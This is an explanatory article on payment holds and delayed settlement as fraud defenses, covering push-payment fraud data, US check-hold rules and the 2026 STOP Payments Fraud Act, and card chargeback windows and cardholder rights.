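# Payment holds and delayed settlement as defenses against fraud

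## How a payment becomes final and where a delay can act

A payment hold is a pause before a bank or payment firm executes a payment or lets the recipient spend money that has arrived. Banks use holds against fraud and error because a payment becomes harder to undo at each step. While the money is still at the payer's bank, a phone call can cancel the order. A day later the money may have passed through several other accounts, and the payer's bank can do little except ask for it back. Some holds begin because a payment looks suspicious. Others, called cooling-off periods, begin automatically after a risky event, such as the addition of a new payee. Card networks get a similar effect by letting banks reverse a payment weeks later.

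Nearly all payments are genuine, so most of the people affected by a delay are honest. Whether the delay is justified depends on how likely fraud is, who could discover it during the delay, and whether the money would have been recovered without it.

### From order to finality

Suppose a customer owes a builder $2,000 and sends the money from a banking app. This is a push payment, which the payer's bank sends on the payer's order. The order names an account and an amount, and the customer's approval of it is the authorization. The bank checks that the order comes from its customer, using a password, a fingerprint or a code, and that the account holds enough money. The bank then submits the order to a payment system, the shared network through which banks pay one another. The European Central Bank's *Glossary of Terms Related to Payment, Clearing and Settlement Systems* (2008) uses "acceptance"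 for the moment when the system takes the order in for processing, possibly after technical checks of its own.

Clearing comes next. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), in which central banks set standards for payment systems, defines it in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* as the transmission, reconciliation and sometimes confirmation of transactions before settlement. Settlement is the step in which money passes between the two banks. A gross settlement system moves the full amount of each payment separately, while a deferred net system adds up the payments in a cycle and moves only the differences. If the customer's bank owes the builder's bank $5 million from the morning's payments and the builder's bank owes it $4.8 million, a single transfer of $200,000 settles them all.

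Settlement becomes final when the transfer is irrevocable and unconditional. CPMI calls this "a legally defined moment", and the law and the system's rules determine when it occurs. On Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks, payments become final almost immediately. Fedwire settles each payment individually in central bank money, and the payment is final as soon as the system has processed it, according to *Wholesale Payment Systems*, a handbook for US bank examiners.

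For the customer, a payment is final once nobody can reverse it without the recipient's consent or a court order. This can happen before or after the banks settle with each other. In a deferred net system, the builder may have the $2,000 within seconds, hours before the banks settle. With a card payment, the banks may settle long before the cardholder loses the right to dispute the charge.

A modern push payment leaves little time to intervene. Faster Payments, the British system for everyday transfers, carries payments of up to £1 million at any hour of any day, and recipients normally have the money within seconds, according to the *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025* (2026) from its operator, Pay.UK. The system carried 5.55 billion payments worth £4.84 trillion in 2025.

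In a pull payment, the recipient's side collects the money, as with checks, direct debits and cards. If the customer pays the builder by card, the builder's terminal sends a request through the builder's bank and the card network to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank approves or declines within a few seconds. This approval is called authorization, and no money has moved yet. The builder's bank later submits the charge for clearing, the issuing bank pays through the network, and the builder's bank credits the builder. In pull payments, the payer's bank receives her consent through the recipient, who stands to gain from it. That is one reason pull payments can be reversed. A bank can return a bad check unpaid, and a cardholder can dispute a charge and obtain a chargeback.

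### Who can notice the fraud

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body of the British banks, separates two kinds of payment fraud. In unauthorized fraud, someone else makes the payment without the account holder's consent, for example with stolen card details. In authorized push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into making the payment. In 2025, UK Finance counted £703.4 million of losses across 3.8 million unauthorized cases, or about £180 per case, and £576.4 million across 248,070 APP cases, or about £2,300 per case.

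The victim of an unauthorized payment has no false belief about it, so a phone alert about a $2,000 transfer she never made is enough to warn her, provided she sees it before the hold ends. UK Finance reports that criminals often trick people into giving up the one-time passcodes that confirm card payments. But a victim who has read out a code still does not know that she is paying for a stranger's purchase, and a plain message about the payment can tell her.

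An APP victim already knows about the payment and wants it to arrive, so notifying her of it won't reveal the fraud. She has to learn of it from another person or from an event that contradicts the fraudster's story. In April 2025, staff at a British bank branch called the police about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and had come back because the roofers wanted £15,000 more. The customers had described the company as very pushy but had not raised the alarm themselves. The roofers were waiting outside in their van, and police arrested both on suspicion of fraud.

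Some APP frauds are much easier to expose than others. In what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a real party, such as the solicitor handling a house purchase, but a criminal supplies different account details. One call to the real solicitor would uncover the fraud. In a malicious payee scam, the victim pays the intended recipient but is deceived about what the money is for, such as a fictitious fund, an online lover's visa problem, or a car that does not exist. UK Finance says that people who believe in an investment are likely to pay regardless of warnings, and that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realize what has happened. Romance victims made 9.7 payments per case on average. A hold of a few hours does little to protect such a victim unless somebody else uses the time to reach her.

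European figures show the same split between instruments. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), finds that in most card fraud the fraudster issued the payment order, whereas manipulation of the payer made up more than half of credit-transfer fraud by value. Customers bore around 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for card fraud. In its press release, EBA (2025) says that strong customer authentication, the European requirement that payers prove their identity in two independent ways, still works against the frauds it was designed to stop, but that manipulation of payers is rising. Stronger authentication does little to prevent manipulation because the real customer gives the order.

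### How fast stolen money moves

A thief who receives a bank transfer needs an account that does not lead back to him. He uses the account of a mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on, sometimes for a fee and sometimes without understanding the scheme. Criminals recruit mules through fake job advertisements, by coercion, or from among the victims of romance scams.

In *Following the Fraud*, a paper for the London think tank RUSI, Westmore and Owen (2025) examined £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank over eight weeks in the summer of 2024. Of the money that came into these accounts, nearly 28% had left within 15 minutes and a further 25% within the hour. Less than 15% was still there after 24 hours. On these figures, a victim who discovers the fraud an hour after paying is too late to stop more than half of the money from leaving the mule account.

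The data come from a single bank, whose parent group also funded the study, and cover only accounts the bank had already identified as mules. Mules that escaped detection may behave differently, perhaps by moving money more slowly. Still, one would expect this general pattern from a thief who knows that the victim may call the bank at any moment.

How the money leaves matters as well as how quickly. Faster Payments carried 57% of the outgoing money, debit cards nearly a fifth, and cash withdrawals a tenth. Each onward transfer adds another institution that the victim's bank must contact, and a cash withdrawal ends the electronic trail.

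### Where to insert the time

A delay can act before the money leaves the payer's bank, before the recipient can spend it, or after the payment, through a right to reverse it.

Cancelling a payment is simple while the payer's bank still holds the money, because no other institution has to cooperate. This bank also knows the customer's habits and can speak to her, but it knows much less about the receiving account. The scammer can also speak to her during the hold, which matters a great deal in APP fraud.

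The recipient's bank can see patterns that the payer's bank cannot, such as a dozen strangers paying into an account whose holder empties it each time. It can credit the money but block its use until the payer has had time to complain. Account age is only of limited help in deciding which accounts to block. Westmore and Owen found that about 60% of the known mule accounts were more than a year old and about 20% were more than five years old. The block also depends on a quick alert from the victim's bank. British banks share a platform on which one bank can open a case in real time and alert the bank that received the money. Blocks also affect honest recipients, such as shops and workers, who have to wait to use money they can already see in their accounts.

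Reversal does not delay the payment, and it suits frauds that come to light slowly, such as goods that never arrive. However, it works only if someone still has the money or is obliged to repay it. A merchant with a continuing business, or the merchant's bank, can cover a reversal, but a mule account that was empty after 15 minutes has nothing left to return. Reversal also leaves the honest recipient unsure for weeks whether a payment will stand.

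Reimbursement is different from recovering the stolen money. When a victim's own bank refunds her, the thief keeps the money and the bank takes the loss. The two are easy to confuse in published figures. UK Finance reports that victims got back £354.3 million of their APP losses in 2025, about 61%, but that sum combines bank refunds with money recovered from the receiving accounts.

### What a hold saves and what it costs

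A simple model puts these considerations together. For each payment that a bank holds:

Expected loss avoided = p × V × q × (1 − r)

Expected cost = (1 − p) × c

A hold is worthwhile when the fraud loss it is expected to prevent, pq(1 − r)V, exceeds the harm it is expected to do to a genuine payer, (1 − p)c. Here p is the chance that the payment is fraudulent, q is the chance that someone notices the fraud and cancels the payment during the hold, r is the share of the money that would have been recovered anyway, V is the amount of the payment, and c is the harm that the delay does if the payer is genuine.

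Suppose, for illustration, that V = $2,000, q = 0.5, r = 0 and c = $1. If a bank holds every payment and one in 10,000 is fraudulent, each hold saves an average of 0.0001 × $2,000 × 0.5, or $0.10, and costs about $1. If the bank holds only payments that its software flags, and 5% of those are fraudulent, each hold saves an average of $50 and costs $0.95. In this second case, 19 of every 20 holds are still false positives (genuine payments held as suspected fraud), but the policy is worthwhile because stopping a fraud saves far more than delaying a genuine payment costs.

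The figure of one in 10,000 is close to British experience. UK Finance counted 486,050 fraudulent Faster Payments in 2025, or about one in 11,400 of the 5.55 billion payments in the *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025*. The true rate must be somewhat higher, because the count covers only reported APP fraud that a bank confirmed. Amounts do little to distinguish fraudulent payments, since a fraudulent Faster Payment averaged about £950 and a Faster Payment of any kind £872.

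With the values above, a hold breaks even when p is about one in 1,000, so flagged payments must be roughly ten times as risky as the average. This threshold is sensitive to q. If only one victim in twenty would recognize the scam during the hold, which may be generous for some investment scams, the threshold rises to about one in 100. It is also sensitive to r. A hold adds little if the bank could easily reverse the payment later, but r is near zero if a mule will have passed the money on within the hour. The 61% that British victims got back does not measure r, because a refund from the victim's own bank recovers nothing from the thief.

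Selective holds also miss some fraud. Suppose a million payments include 100 frauds, and the software flags 1,000 payments, of which 50 are fraudulent. Holding those 1,000 saves $50,000 and costs $950, but the other 50 frauds go through without a hold. Holding all million payments would save $100,000 and cost almost $1 million.

Using a flat $1 for c obscures how widely it varies between payments. Most people would not notice if a transfer to a relative took an hour longer, but a late payment on a house purchase can do real damage. *Fast payments*, an article in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements, notes that instant systems give businesses faster and cheaper access to funds, and that governments used them to get Covid-19 benefits to people in need. Delay reduces that value. Longer holds tend to raise both q and c, so the model can't be used to find the best length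 without data on both.

The model also treats p as fixed, although criminals respond to what banks do. A hold may deter some thieves who expect the money to sit for a day, and a count of cancelled payments leaves out the frauds it deterred. But criminals may also switch methods. Malicious redirection fell from over half of British APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, which UK Finance attributes partly to warnings and customer education. Malicious payee scams, which warnings do less to prevent, rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million, although many of the cases confirmed that year had probably begun earlier. Westmore and Owen warn that holds may cause a similar shift, with criminals taking more of the money out through debit cards as banks gain more time to examine suspicious transfers.

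## Check holds and funds-availability rules in the United States

A bank that accepts a check does not yet know whether it is good. If a plumber deposits a customer's $2,000 check, his bank must present it to the customer's bank (the paying bank) to collect the money. The paying bank may refuse because the account is empty, the customer has stopped payment, or the check is forged. A hold protects the plumber's bank against that refusal, but it makes the plumber wait for his money even though the check is usually good.

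No federal statute limited these holds until 1987. A bank that held a deposit longer than necessary reduced its risk and, once the paying bank had paid, could use the money until it released the deposit. Meanwhile, the customer might pay bills late or bounce checks. The Expedited Funds Availability Act was meant to "end excessive holds on customer deposits," according to the Senate report quoted in *Responding to Counterfeit Instrument Scams and Mail-Related Check Fraud* (Benton, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The Act, which took effect in September 1988, sets the latest day on which a bank must release a deposit, but any bank may release the money sooner.

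### The deadlines

The Federal Reserve carries out the Act through Regulation CC. The current text is in the eCFR's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks (Regulation CC)* (1988), the government's online edition of the rule. The regulation counts time in business days, starting the day after the deposit.

Banks must make some deposits available on the next business day. These include cash handed to a teller, wire transfers and other electronic credits for which the bank has received the money, US Treasury checks, and most checks on an account at the same bank. The next-day rule also covers several kinds of check that Congress considered unlikely to bounce, if the payee deposits them with a teller. The most important is the cashier's check, which a bank draws on itself, so the bank owes the money rather than its customer. Others include certified checks, postal money orders, and state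 and local government checks. If the payee uses an ATM instead, the deadline for these checks generally moves to the second business day.

For most other checks, the bank must release the first $275 of a day's deposits on the next business day and the rest on the second. It may make the customer wait one more day to withdraw the money in cash or send it electronically, but it must still release $550 for those purposes by 5 p.m. on the second day. If the plumber deposits his $2,000 check on Monday, he can use $275 on Tuesday and write checks against the remaining $1,725 on Wednesday. If the bank uses the extra day, it can limit him to withdrawing $550 of that $1,725 in cash on Wednesday and the other $1,175 on Thursday.

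These amounts change every five years in line with consumer prices. On July 1, 2025, the next-day amount rose from $225 to $275 and the cash amount from $450 to $550. The large-deposit threshold, used in the exceptions below, rose from $5,525 to $6,725.

The deadlines apply whether or not the paying bank has paid. Regulation CC leaves the plumber's bank free to take the $2,000 back from his account if the check is returned unpaid. Money can therefore be available to a customer days before the payment is final.

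### When a bank may hold a check for longer

Section 229.13 of the regulation lists six exceptions. In most of them, the bank may add a "reasonable period" to the normal deadline. The regulation presumes that five extra business days are reasonable for an ordinary check, which moves the deadline from the second business day to the seventh. A bank may hold the check longer, but must then prove that the extra time was reasonable.

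| Exception | When it applies | Latest release of most checks | Notice to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account | First 30 days, unless the customer already had an account at the bank | Ninth business day for amounts above $6,725 in Treasury, cashier's and similar checks; no fixed deadline for ordinary checks | The bank's general policy, before the account opens |
| Large deposit | Checks totaling more than $6,725 in one day; covers only the excess | Seventh business day | Written notice of the reason and the release date |
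| Redeposited check | A bank has already returned the check unpaid | Seventh business day | As for a large deposit |
| Repeated overdrafts | Balance below zero on six banking days in six months, or on two days by $6,725 or more; lasts six months after the last overdraft | Seventh business day | As for a large deposit, or one notice for the whole period |
| Reasonable cause to doubt collectibility | Facts suggest that the paying bank will not pay | Seventh business day | As for a large deposit, with the bank's grounds for doubt |
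| Emergency | War, equipment failure, another bank's suspension of payments, or a similar event | A reasonable period after the emergency ends | In a reasonable form and time |

The bank normally gives written notice when the customer makes the deposit. If the customer used an ATM, or the bank learned the relevant facts later, it has until the next business day.

Reasonable cause is the exception that matters most for fraud. The bank needs facts that would give a reasonable person a "well-grounded belief" that the check is uncollectible. The FDIC's *VI-1 Expedited Funds Availability Act* (2024), a chapter of its manual for bank examiners, gives examples. A bank may invoke the exception if the paying bank reports that the account lacks funds or if the check is dated more than six months earlier. It may not do so because of the depositor's race or national origin, or merely because the item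 is a cashier's check. The rule against judging a check by its type keeps banks from using the exception to bring back long routine holds, but it also means that a bank may have no legal ground for holding a well-made counterfeit.

None of the six exceptions lets a bank hold an incoming wire transfer past the business day after it receives the money, even if the bank suspects that the sender is a fraud victim.

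### A counterfeit cashier's check, day by day

Suppose a woman with $600 in her account advertises a motorcycle online for $1,800. A buyer sends her a cashier's check for $4,800 and asks her to wire the extra $3,000 to a shipping company. Benton describes this overpayment trick as one of several common uses of counterfeit checks.

On Monday, she deposits the check with a teller. The check carries the name of a real bank, and nothing about it looks wrong.

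On Tuesday, her bank must make the full $4,800 available, and her app shows $5,400. A bank may wait an extra day before letting a customer wire out money from an ordinary check, but not from a cashier's check that the payee deposits with a teller.

On Wednesday, she wires the $3,000, which leaves $2,400 in the account. The wire becomes final almost at once.

The following Monday, the bank named on the check returns it unpaid, reporting that it never issued the check. Her bank takes back the $4,800, and her balance falls to minus $2,400. She has lost her $600 and owes the bank $2,400, which adds up to the $3,000 she wired. If the buyer has also collected the motorcycle, she has lost that too.

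The return date is only an example, since some counterfeits come back sooner and others later. Her bank acted properly when it released the money as the law required and took it back after the check failed. She mistakenly assumed that the check had been paid because the money was available. Benton reports that many consumers and businesses believe a cashier's check or money order cannot bounce.

Scammers benefit from that belief, and also from the law, which requires banks to release the money on these items sooner than on an ordinary check. Congress had reason to treat them as safe in 1987. A bank or a government rarely runs out of money, so a genuine cashier's check or Treasury check is very likely to be good. But a financially sound issuer is no protection if the check is counterfeit. The tools for making a convincing counterfeit were expensive and hard to find in 1987, whereas ordinary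 software and printers can now produce one that looks identical to the original.

Scammers use the same method with other stories. A "mystery shopper" receives a check to deposit and instructions to send part of the money through a wire service, supposedly to test it. In a version aimed at law firms, a fake client asks a firm to collect a debt. The supposed debtor promptly sends a counterfeit check, and the firm forwards the money, less its fee, before the check is returned unpaid.

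A hold is unusually effective against this kind of fraud because it works even if the victim, here the motorcycle seller, still believes the buyer's story. The bank named on the check will discover the counterfeit during routine processing. A hold until the seventh business day would have kept her from withdrawing the $4,800 until Wednesday of the second week, two days after the check was returned.

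Banks can sometimes verify a check or money order without waiting to see whether it is returned. The Treasury runs a website for verifying its checks, and the Postal Service has a phone line for its money orders. Benton also suggests training the staff who handle wires to notice when a customer who rarely sends them wants to send one just after depositing a cashier's check from a stranger. Staff can then warn the customer before the money leaves her account, though she may still insist on sending it.

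### Stolen checks and the size of the problem

Stolen checks are harder to catch with a short hold. A thief takes an envelope from a mailbox, erases the payee's name with chemicals, writes in another, and deposits the check in an account he controls. The check is genuine and the account it draws on may have enough money, so the paying bank may well pay it. Nobody discovers the fraud until the person who wrote the check looks at her statement or the intended payee complains, which could be weeks later. If the thief has emptied his account by then, his bank can't recover the money from it, even though it has the right to.

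Many banks offer business customers positive pay, a service that detects fraudulent checks earlier. The business sends its bank a list of the checks it has written. If a check does not match the list, the bank asks the business before paying it. Positive pay requires no hold on the deposit, but it protects only the accounts that use it.

Mail theft drives much of the recent growth in check fraud. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, received 15,417 reports of mail-related check fraud during six months of 2023, according to Benton. Those reports involved more than $688 million in transactions. Suspicious activity reports on check fraud of all kinds nearly doubled between 2021 and 2023. Counterfeit-check scams produce fewer official complaints. The Federal Trade Commission received 13,616 complaints about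 fake checks in 2024, though many victims never report a scam.

PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026) reports the most recent figures, which come from the Federal Reserve's 2026 survey of risk officers at more than 400 financial institutions. In the survey, 63% of institutions had seen attempted check fraud and 31% had lost money to it. Only debit card fraud was more common, while 19% of institutions reported attempted wire transfer fraud. These percentages don't measure how much money the institutions lost.

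Criminals stole more than $1.3 billion through check fraud in 2023 and 2024 combined, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026), a California Republican. The Federal Reserve processed nearly 3 billion commercial checks in 2024. If it processed a similar number in 2023, the losses come to roughly 20 cents a check, and less if we include the checks that private networks handled. Most depositors would probably give up more than 20 cents to avoid waiting an extra week for their money, so a longer hold on every check would be hard to justify.

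### Who pays for a hold

The harm from holding a good check depends heavily on how much other money the customer has. Suppose a worker with $80 in her account deposits a good $900 paycheck at 4 p.m. on a Friday. If her bank has a 2 p.m. cutoff, Regulation CC lets it treat the check as a Monday deposit. She can use $275 on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday. If her landlord collects $700 in rent on Monday and the bank pays it, her account is overdrawn by $620. The same wait would hardly affect a customer with $5,000 in the account.

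If the bank doubts the paycheck, it can place an exception hold that covers even the first $275, and most of the money may not reach her until the Wednesday 12 days after she went to the bank. Someone who cannot wait that long may take the next paycheck to a check casher, which pays cash immediately but charges a fee.

The regulation gives depositors limited protection against overdraft fees. If the bank gives a depositor written notice of the hold when she makes the deposit, it may charge her for an overdraft that the hold causes. If it doesn't, and the check turns out to be good, it generally may not charge her unless its later notice explains that she may be entitled to a refund. In that case she has to ask for the money back, so a customer who misses or does not understand the notice pays the fee even though the check was good.

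People with low balances are also more exposed to some of the holds. The exception for repeated overdrafts applies to customers whose balances often fall below zero. Banks have reason to be cautious with these customers, who have less money to cover a returned check. But this means the customers who would struggle most with a delay may lose the normal deadlines for six months.

Fraud statistics measure stolen money, so they leave out costs such as the overdraft fee a worker pays because her bank held a genuine paycheck. This makes the benefits of a longer hold easier to quantify than the harm.

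### The dispute over longer holds

Banks argue that the law solved the 1987 problem of long check holds but left them exposed to fraud. At a House subcommittee hearing in 2026, the chairman, Representative Andy Barr, said that the main risk used to be banks holding checks for too long and is now criminals emptying accounts before anyone can investigate. American Banker's *Inside the $16.6B fight to stop America's scam epidemic* reports that witnesses for community banks and credit unions asked for more flexibility to hold suspicious deposits. An official of the Independent Community Bankers of America later told American Banker that fraud losses at some community banks "now exceed their loan losses."

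The law already allows a bank to hold a check it has reason to doubt, so the banks have to show that this exception is too narrow. They have a good argument about counterfeits, because a flawless fake gives the teller no facts to justify a hold. For stolen checks, a hold that ends on the seventh business day may be too short. Gorshein, Nionakis and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight write in *Proposed House Bill Aims to Expand Holds for Suspected Fraudulent Checks* (2026) that banks often have to release a deposit before their fraud departments have finished checking it, and then absorb the loss.

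One argument for keeping the present limits is that banks would tend to hold too many checks without them, because holding a fraudulent check saves the bank from a loss, while a mistaken hold mostly hurts the customer. Regulation CC reduces banks' old incentive to earn interest on held money by requiring them to pay interest on an interest-bearing account from the day they receive credit for the check. But many checking accounts pay no interest, and the requirement doesn't help a worker who needs her wages.

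In the 2026 hearing, the consumer side focused on who should bear scam losses. Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America argued for sharing liability among the companies involved, and pointed to the British system as evidence that this works. Democrats have proposed splitting losses from certain fraudulently induced electronic transfers equally between the victim's bank and the receiving bank. The community bankers' association opposes such a shift. Liability rules also affect holds, because a bank that must refund victims has more reason to investigate quickly, but also to hold more payments.

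In June 2025, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published a request for information on payments fraud, with comments due by September 18. They asked how they could use their existing powers against it. Their powers over holds are limited, because the Federal Reserve must write the funds-availability rules jointly with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which did not join the request. Regulators also cannot remove protections that the Act guarantees unless Congress acts.

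As introduced on June 18, 2026, Representative Kim's bill, H.R. 9331, the *STOP Payments Fraud Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let a bank hold a check or an incoming wire on "reasonable suspicion" of fraud. The bank would need indicators that would make a reasonable person suspect fraud, a lower standard than a well-grounded belief that a check is uncollectible. It would have to give the customer its reasons in writing, and it could not base a decision about a wire on a whole class of transfers or people. The original text set no maximum for these holds and left their length to the Federal Reserve and the CFPB. It also removed Treasury checks and cashier's checks from the list of deposits that must be available the next day.

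The House Financial Services Committee narrowed the bill before approving it. The first hold could last up to 10 days and an extended hold up to 45, according to the summary on PRIA's bill-tracking page, *STOP Payments Fraud Act of 2026*. Accounts in circumstances that regulators identify as riskier could face holds of up to 60 days per occurrence. The committee also dropped the permanent end to next-day treatment for Treasury and cashier's checks. When fraud losses are serious, regulators could instead put either type on the ordinary second-day schedule for up to a year at a time.

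The 10-day limit may change little for checks. Under the present rules, banks can already hold a check deposited on Monday until Wednesday of the following week, nine days later. The larger changes are the lower standard of suspicion, the possible 45-day wait, and the inclusion of wires. A longer hold would give the writer of a stolen check more time to notice the theft, but it would add little protection for the motorcycle seller if her counterfeit check came back within a week. If banks use the lower standard to flag more deposits, a larger share of the people waiting up to 45 days will probably be honest.

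The committee approved the bill 51–0 on June 30, and its cosponsors are one Republican and two Democrats. The American Bankers Association told the committee that more time to verify Treasury and cashier's checks would protect consumers from significant losses, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances ABA-backed bills on fair credit liability, check fraud* (2026). FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *STOP Payments Fraud Act of 2026* (2026), shows that the amended bill went onto the House calendar on September 1 and lists no floor vote since. The Senate would also have to pass it.

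Even then, much of the dispute would move to the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, which would write the rules. Gorshein and colleagues expect banks to lobby for long, flexible holds and consumer advocates to seek strict limits. Democrats at the hearing accused the Trump administration of halting the CFPB's work and dismissing its staff, so whether it can do its share is also in dispute. The amended bill would give the two agencies a year to finish the rules. It would also order the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to study how banks use holds, but that report would be due nine months after the final rules.

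## Card chargebacks and dispute windows

A merchant usually has the money from a card sale within a few days, but the cardholder's bank can take it back months later through a chargeback. Unlike a check hold, this arrangement pays the merchant early and gives the customer several months to dispute the charge.

Both law and card network rules protect cardholders. Laws such as the US Fair Credit Billing Act give them rights against their own banks. Visa's and Mastercard's rules, which bind the banks in their networks by contract, let the cardholder's bank recover the money from the merchant's bank. Most people never notice the difference, because a single complaint to the bank usually starts the process. But the deadlines differ, and for some purchases only the network rules apply.

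### A dispute from claim to arbitration

Suppose a woman pays a furniture shop $800 by Visa card on March 1 for a table due on May 1. The table doesn't come, and the shop stops answering her emails.

She reports this to her bank. Under Visa's April 2024 rules, the bank can file a dispute until August 29, which is 120 days after the last date she expected the table (Visa, 2024). For goods with a distant delivery date, the bank must file within 540 days of the payment. If the shop gave no delivery date, the bank must wait 15 days before filing, presumably so that slow parcels don't turn into disputes.

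Her bank usually gives her a provisional credit of $800 while the case is open, and can take it back if the shop wins. Her bank also collects $800 through the network from the shop's bank, called the acquirer, which normally charges the shop. So the shop loses the money at the start and has to argue to get it back.

The bank also assigns a reason code, which determines what evidence counts. The missing table falls under Visa's code 13.1, for goods or services not received, and proof that it reached the agreed address would defeat the claim. If the cardholder instead denied ordering a table online, the code would be 10.4, for fraud in sales without the card present. The shop would then need evidence linking her to the order. Visa accepts proof of delivery to an address that matches the bank's records, or three details, such as the device, email address and phone number, that match an earlier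 purchase she did not dispute.

The acquirer has 30 days to reply, but the merchant has less time. *Dispute timeframes* (2023), a guide by the payment processor Adyen, lists a limit of 18 days for merchants to answer a Visa dispute. Since July 2025, the limit has been nine days for domestic payments in the United States and Canada.

If the shop claims that it delivered the table, her bank can drop the case or start pre-arbitration by submitting new information. If the banks still disagree, hers can ask Visa to decide. In fraud claims, the shop's evidence goes straight into pre-arbitration. Her bank generally has to review that evidence with her and explain why she still disputes the charge. If her bank maintains the dispute, the acquirer has to decide whether to take the case to Visa.

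Mastercard's process is similar. Mastercard's *Dispute Resolution Cycle* calls the acquirer's reply a second presentment, which moves the money back to the acquirer while the case continues. Chargebacks911, a company that contests disputes for merchants, gives most of the Mastercard limits below in *Mastercard Chargeback Time Limit*, *Mastercard Chargeback Process* and *Mastercard Chargeback Arbitration*.

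| Step | Visa, undelivered goods | Visa, fraud | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardholder's bank files | 120 days from payment or expected delivery, at most 540 from payment | 120 days from payment | 90 or 120 days by type of dispute, up to 540 in some cases |
| Acquirer replies | 30 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Cardholder's bank responds | 30 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Acquirer responds again | 30 days | No such step | 30 days |
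| Filing for arbitration | 10 days, by the cardholder's bank | 10 days, by the acquirer | After the acquirer refuses or its 30 days end |

If everyone used every day allowed, the claim over the table could reach arbitration on December 7, more than nine months after the payment. Few disputes of this size are worth taking that far. Visa charges $600 for a ruling, according to Chargeflow's *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship*, a guide from another company that handles disputes for merchants.

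### The cardholder's legal rights

Card networks change their rules often, mostly in spring and fall releases, according to PayPal's *Card Network Updates* (2026). The networks cannot remove rights that a statute guarantees.

For American credit cards, the main statute is the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, which federal regulators implement through Regulation Z. A cardholder can dispute billing errors, including charges she did not authorize and charges for goods the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The bank must receive her written notice within 60 days after sending the first statement that shows the error. It then has two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Until it does, she does not have to pay the disputed amount, and the bank may not report it as overdue. Regulation Z also caps her liability for unauthorized use at $50.

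Sixty days is a short dispute period for furniture. If the $800 charge first appeared on a statement sent on March 15 and the period began then, it would end on May 14, 13 days after the missed delivery. Visa's deadline is three and a half months later.

If a table bought by credit card arrives with a cracked top, Regulation Z may let the buyer withhold the amount she still owes her bank for it. She must first try to settle with the shop, and the price must exceed $50. The sale must also have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her home, which can be hard to establish for an online order.

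Debit cards and most electronic transfers by consumers come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E. Here the cost of a stolen card depends on how soon its owner reports it:

- If she reports the loss within two business days of learning about it, she is liable for at most $50.
- If she takes longer, her liability can reach $500.
- If she fails to report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing it, there is no cap on her liability for transfers made after those 60 days and before she tells the bank.

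A bank can charge a debit cardholder for losses beyond $50 only if it shows that an earlier report would have prevented them. Suppose she discovers on Monday that her card is missing. The thief withdraws $200 that day and $600 on Thursday. If she calls the bank on Tuesday, she is liable for $50. If she waits until Friday, she is liable for $500. Visa and Mastercard have zero-liability policies that often spare her these amounts.

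Regulation E also normally gives the bank ten business days to investigate. The bank can take up to 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases, if it provisionally puts the money back in the account by the end of those ten days. This provisional credit matters more with a debit card than a credit card because the customer may need the missing money for rent.

Regulation E does not count a shop's failure to deliver a table as an error. A buyer who paid by debit card may still sue the shop, but her best chance of getting the money back through her bank is a chargeback under the card network's rules.

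British credit card users have a stronger right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which makes the lender liable alongside the seller for a breach of contract or misrepresentation. It covers items priced above £100 and up to £30,000, even if the buyer paid only part of the price by card. A buyer who puts a £50 deposit for a £500 sofa on her credit card and pays the rest by bank transfer can claim the full £500 from the card company if the shop closes before delivering it. In England and Wales, she generally has six years to bring a contract claim, much longer than she would have to request a chargeback.

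Section 75 does not cover debit cards, and it requires a link between the lender, the buyer and the seller. An intermediary that takes the payment and passes it on can break that link. A debit card user in the same position would have to ask her bank for a chargeback, which could recover at most the £50 she paid by card.

### Who pays for the window

A merchant that loses a dispute has to return the money and may already have shipped the goods. If the merchant has closed, its acquirer has to cover the chargeback. Every sale for future delivery therefore exposes the acquirer to a loss, much as a loan would. To protect itself, an acquirer may wait a week or more before paying the merchant for each sale. It may also keep a rolling reserve, a share of the merchant's sales that it releases after a fixed period.

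Suppose the furniture shop sells $100,000 a month by card, and its acquirer keeps 10% for six months. Ignoring fees, the shop receives $90,000 in each of the first six months. In the seventh, the acquirer keeps another $10,000 but releases the $10,000 from the first month, so the shop receives $100,000. From then on, the acquirer holds $60,000 of the shop's money.

If the shop has to borrow $60,000 at 12% to replace that cash, the reserve costs it $7,200 a year, or 0.6% of its $1.2 million in sales. If monthly sales double, the reserve rises to $120,000 over the next six months, while the shop also needs cash to buy more stock.

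The $60,000 reserve is far larger than ordinary disputes require. If customers dispute 0.5% of the shop's $100,000 in monthly sales, disputes come to $500 a month. The acquirer holds the reserve in case the shop fails. Because delivery takes two months, customers have paid for about $200,000 of furniture they have not received. If the shop closes and they all dispute their payments, the reserve covers $60,000 and the acquirer loses $140,000. Covering the whole $200,000 would mean holding two months of sales, which a small shop might not survive.

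Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, a notice from January 2021, reports a large increase in disputes over undelivered goods and services because merchants became insolvent during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some of these disputes could fall on merchants that had delivered what they sold. For example, a supermarket that sold a restaurant chain's gift card could face a dispute up to 540 days later if the chain went bankrupt. Since October 2021, Visa has given cardholders less time to bring such disputes over gift cards with no expiration date.

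### Disputes and false claims

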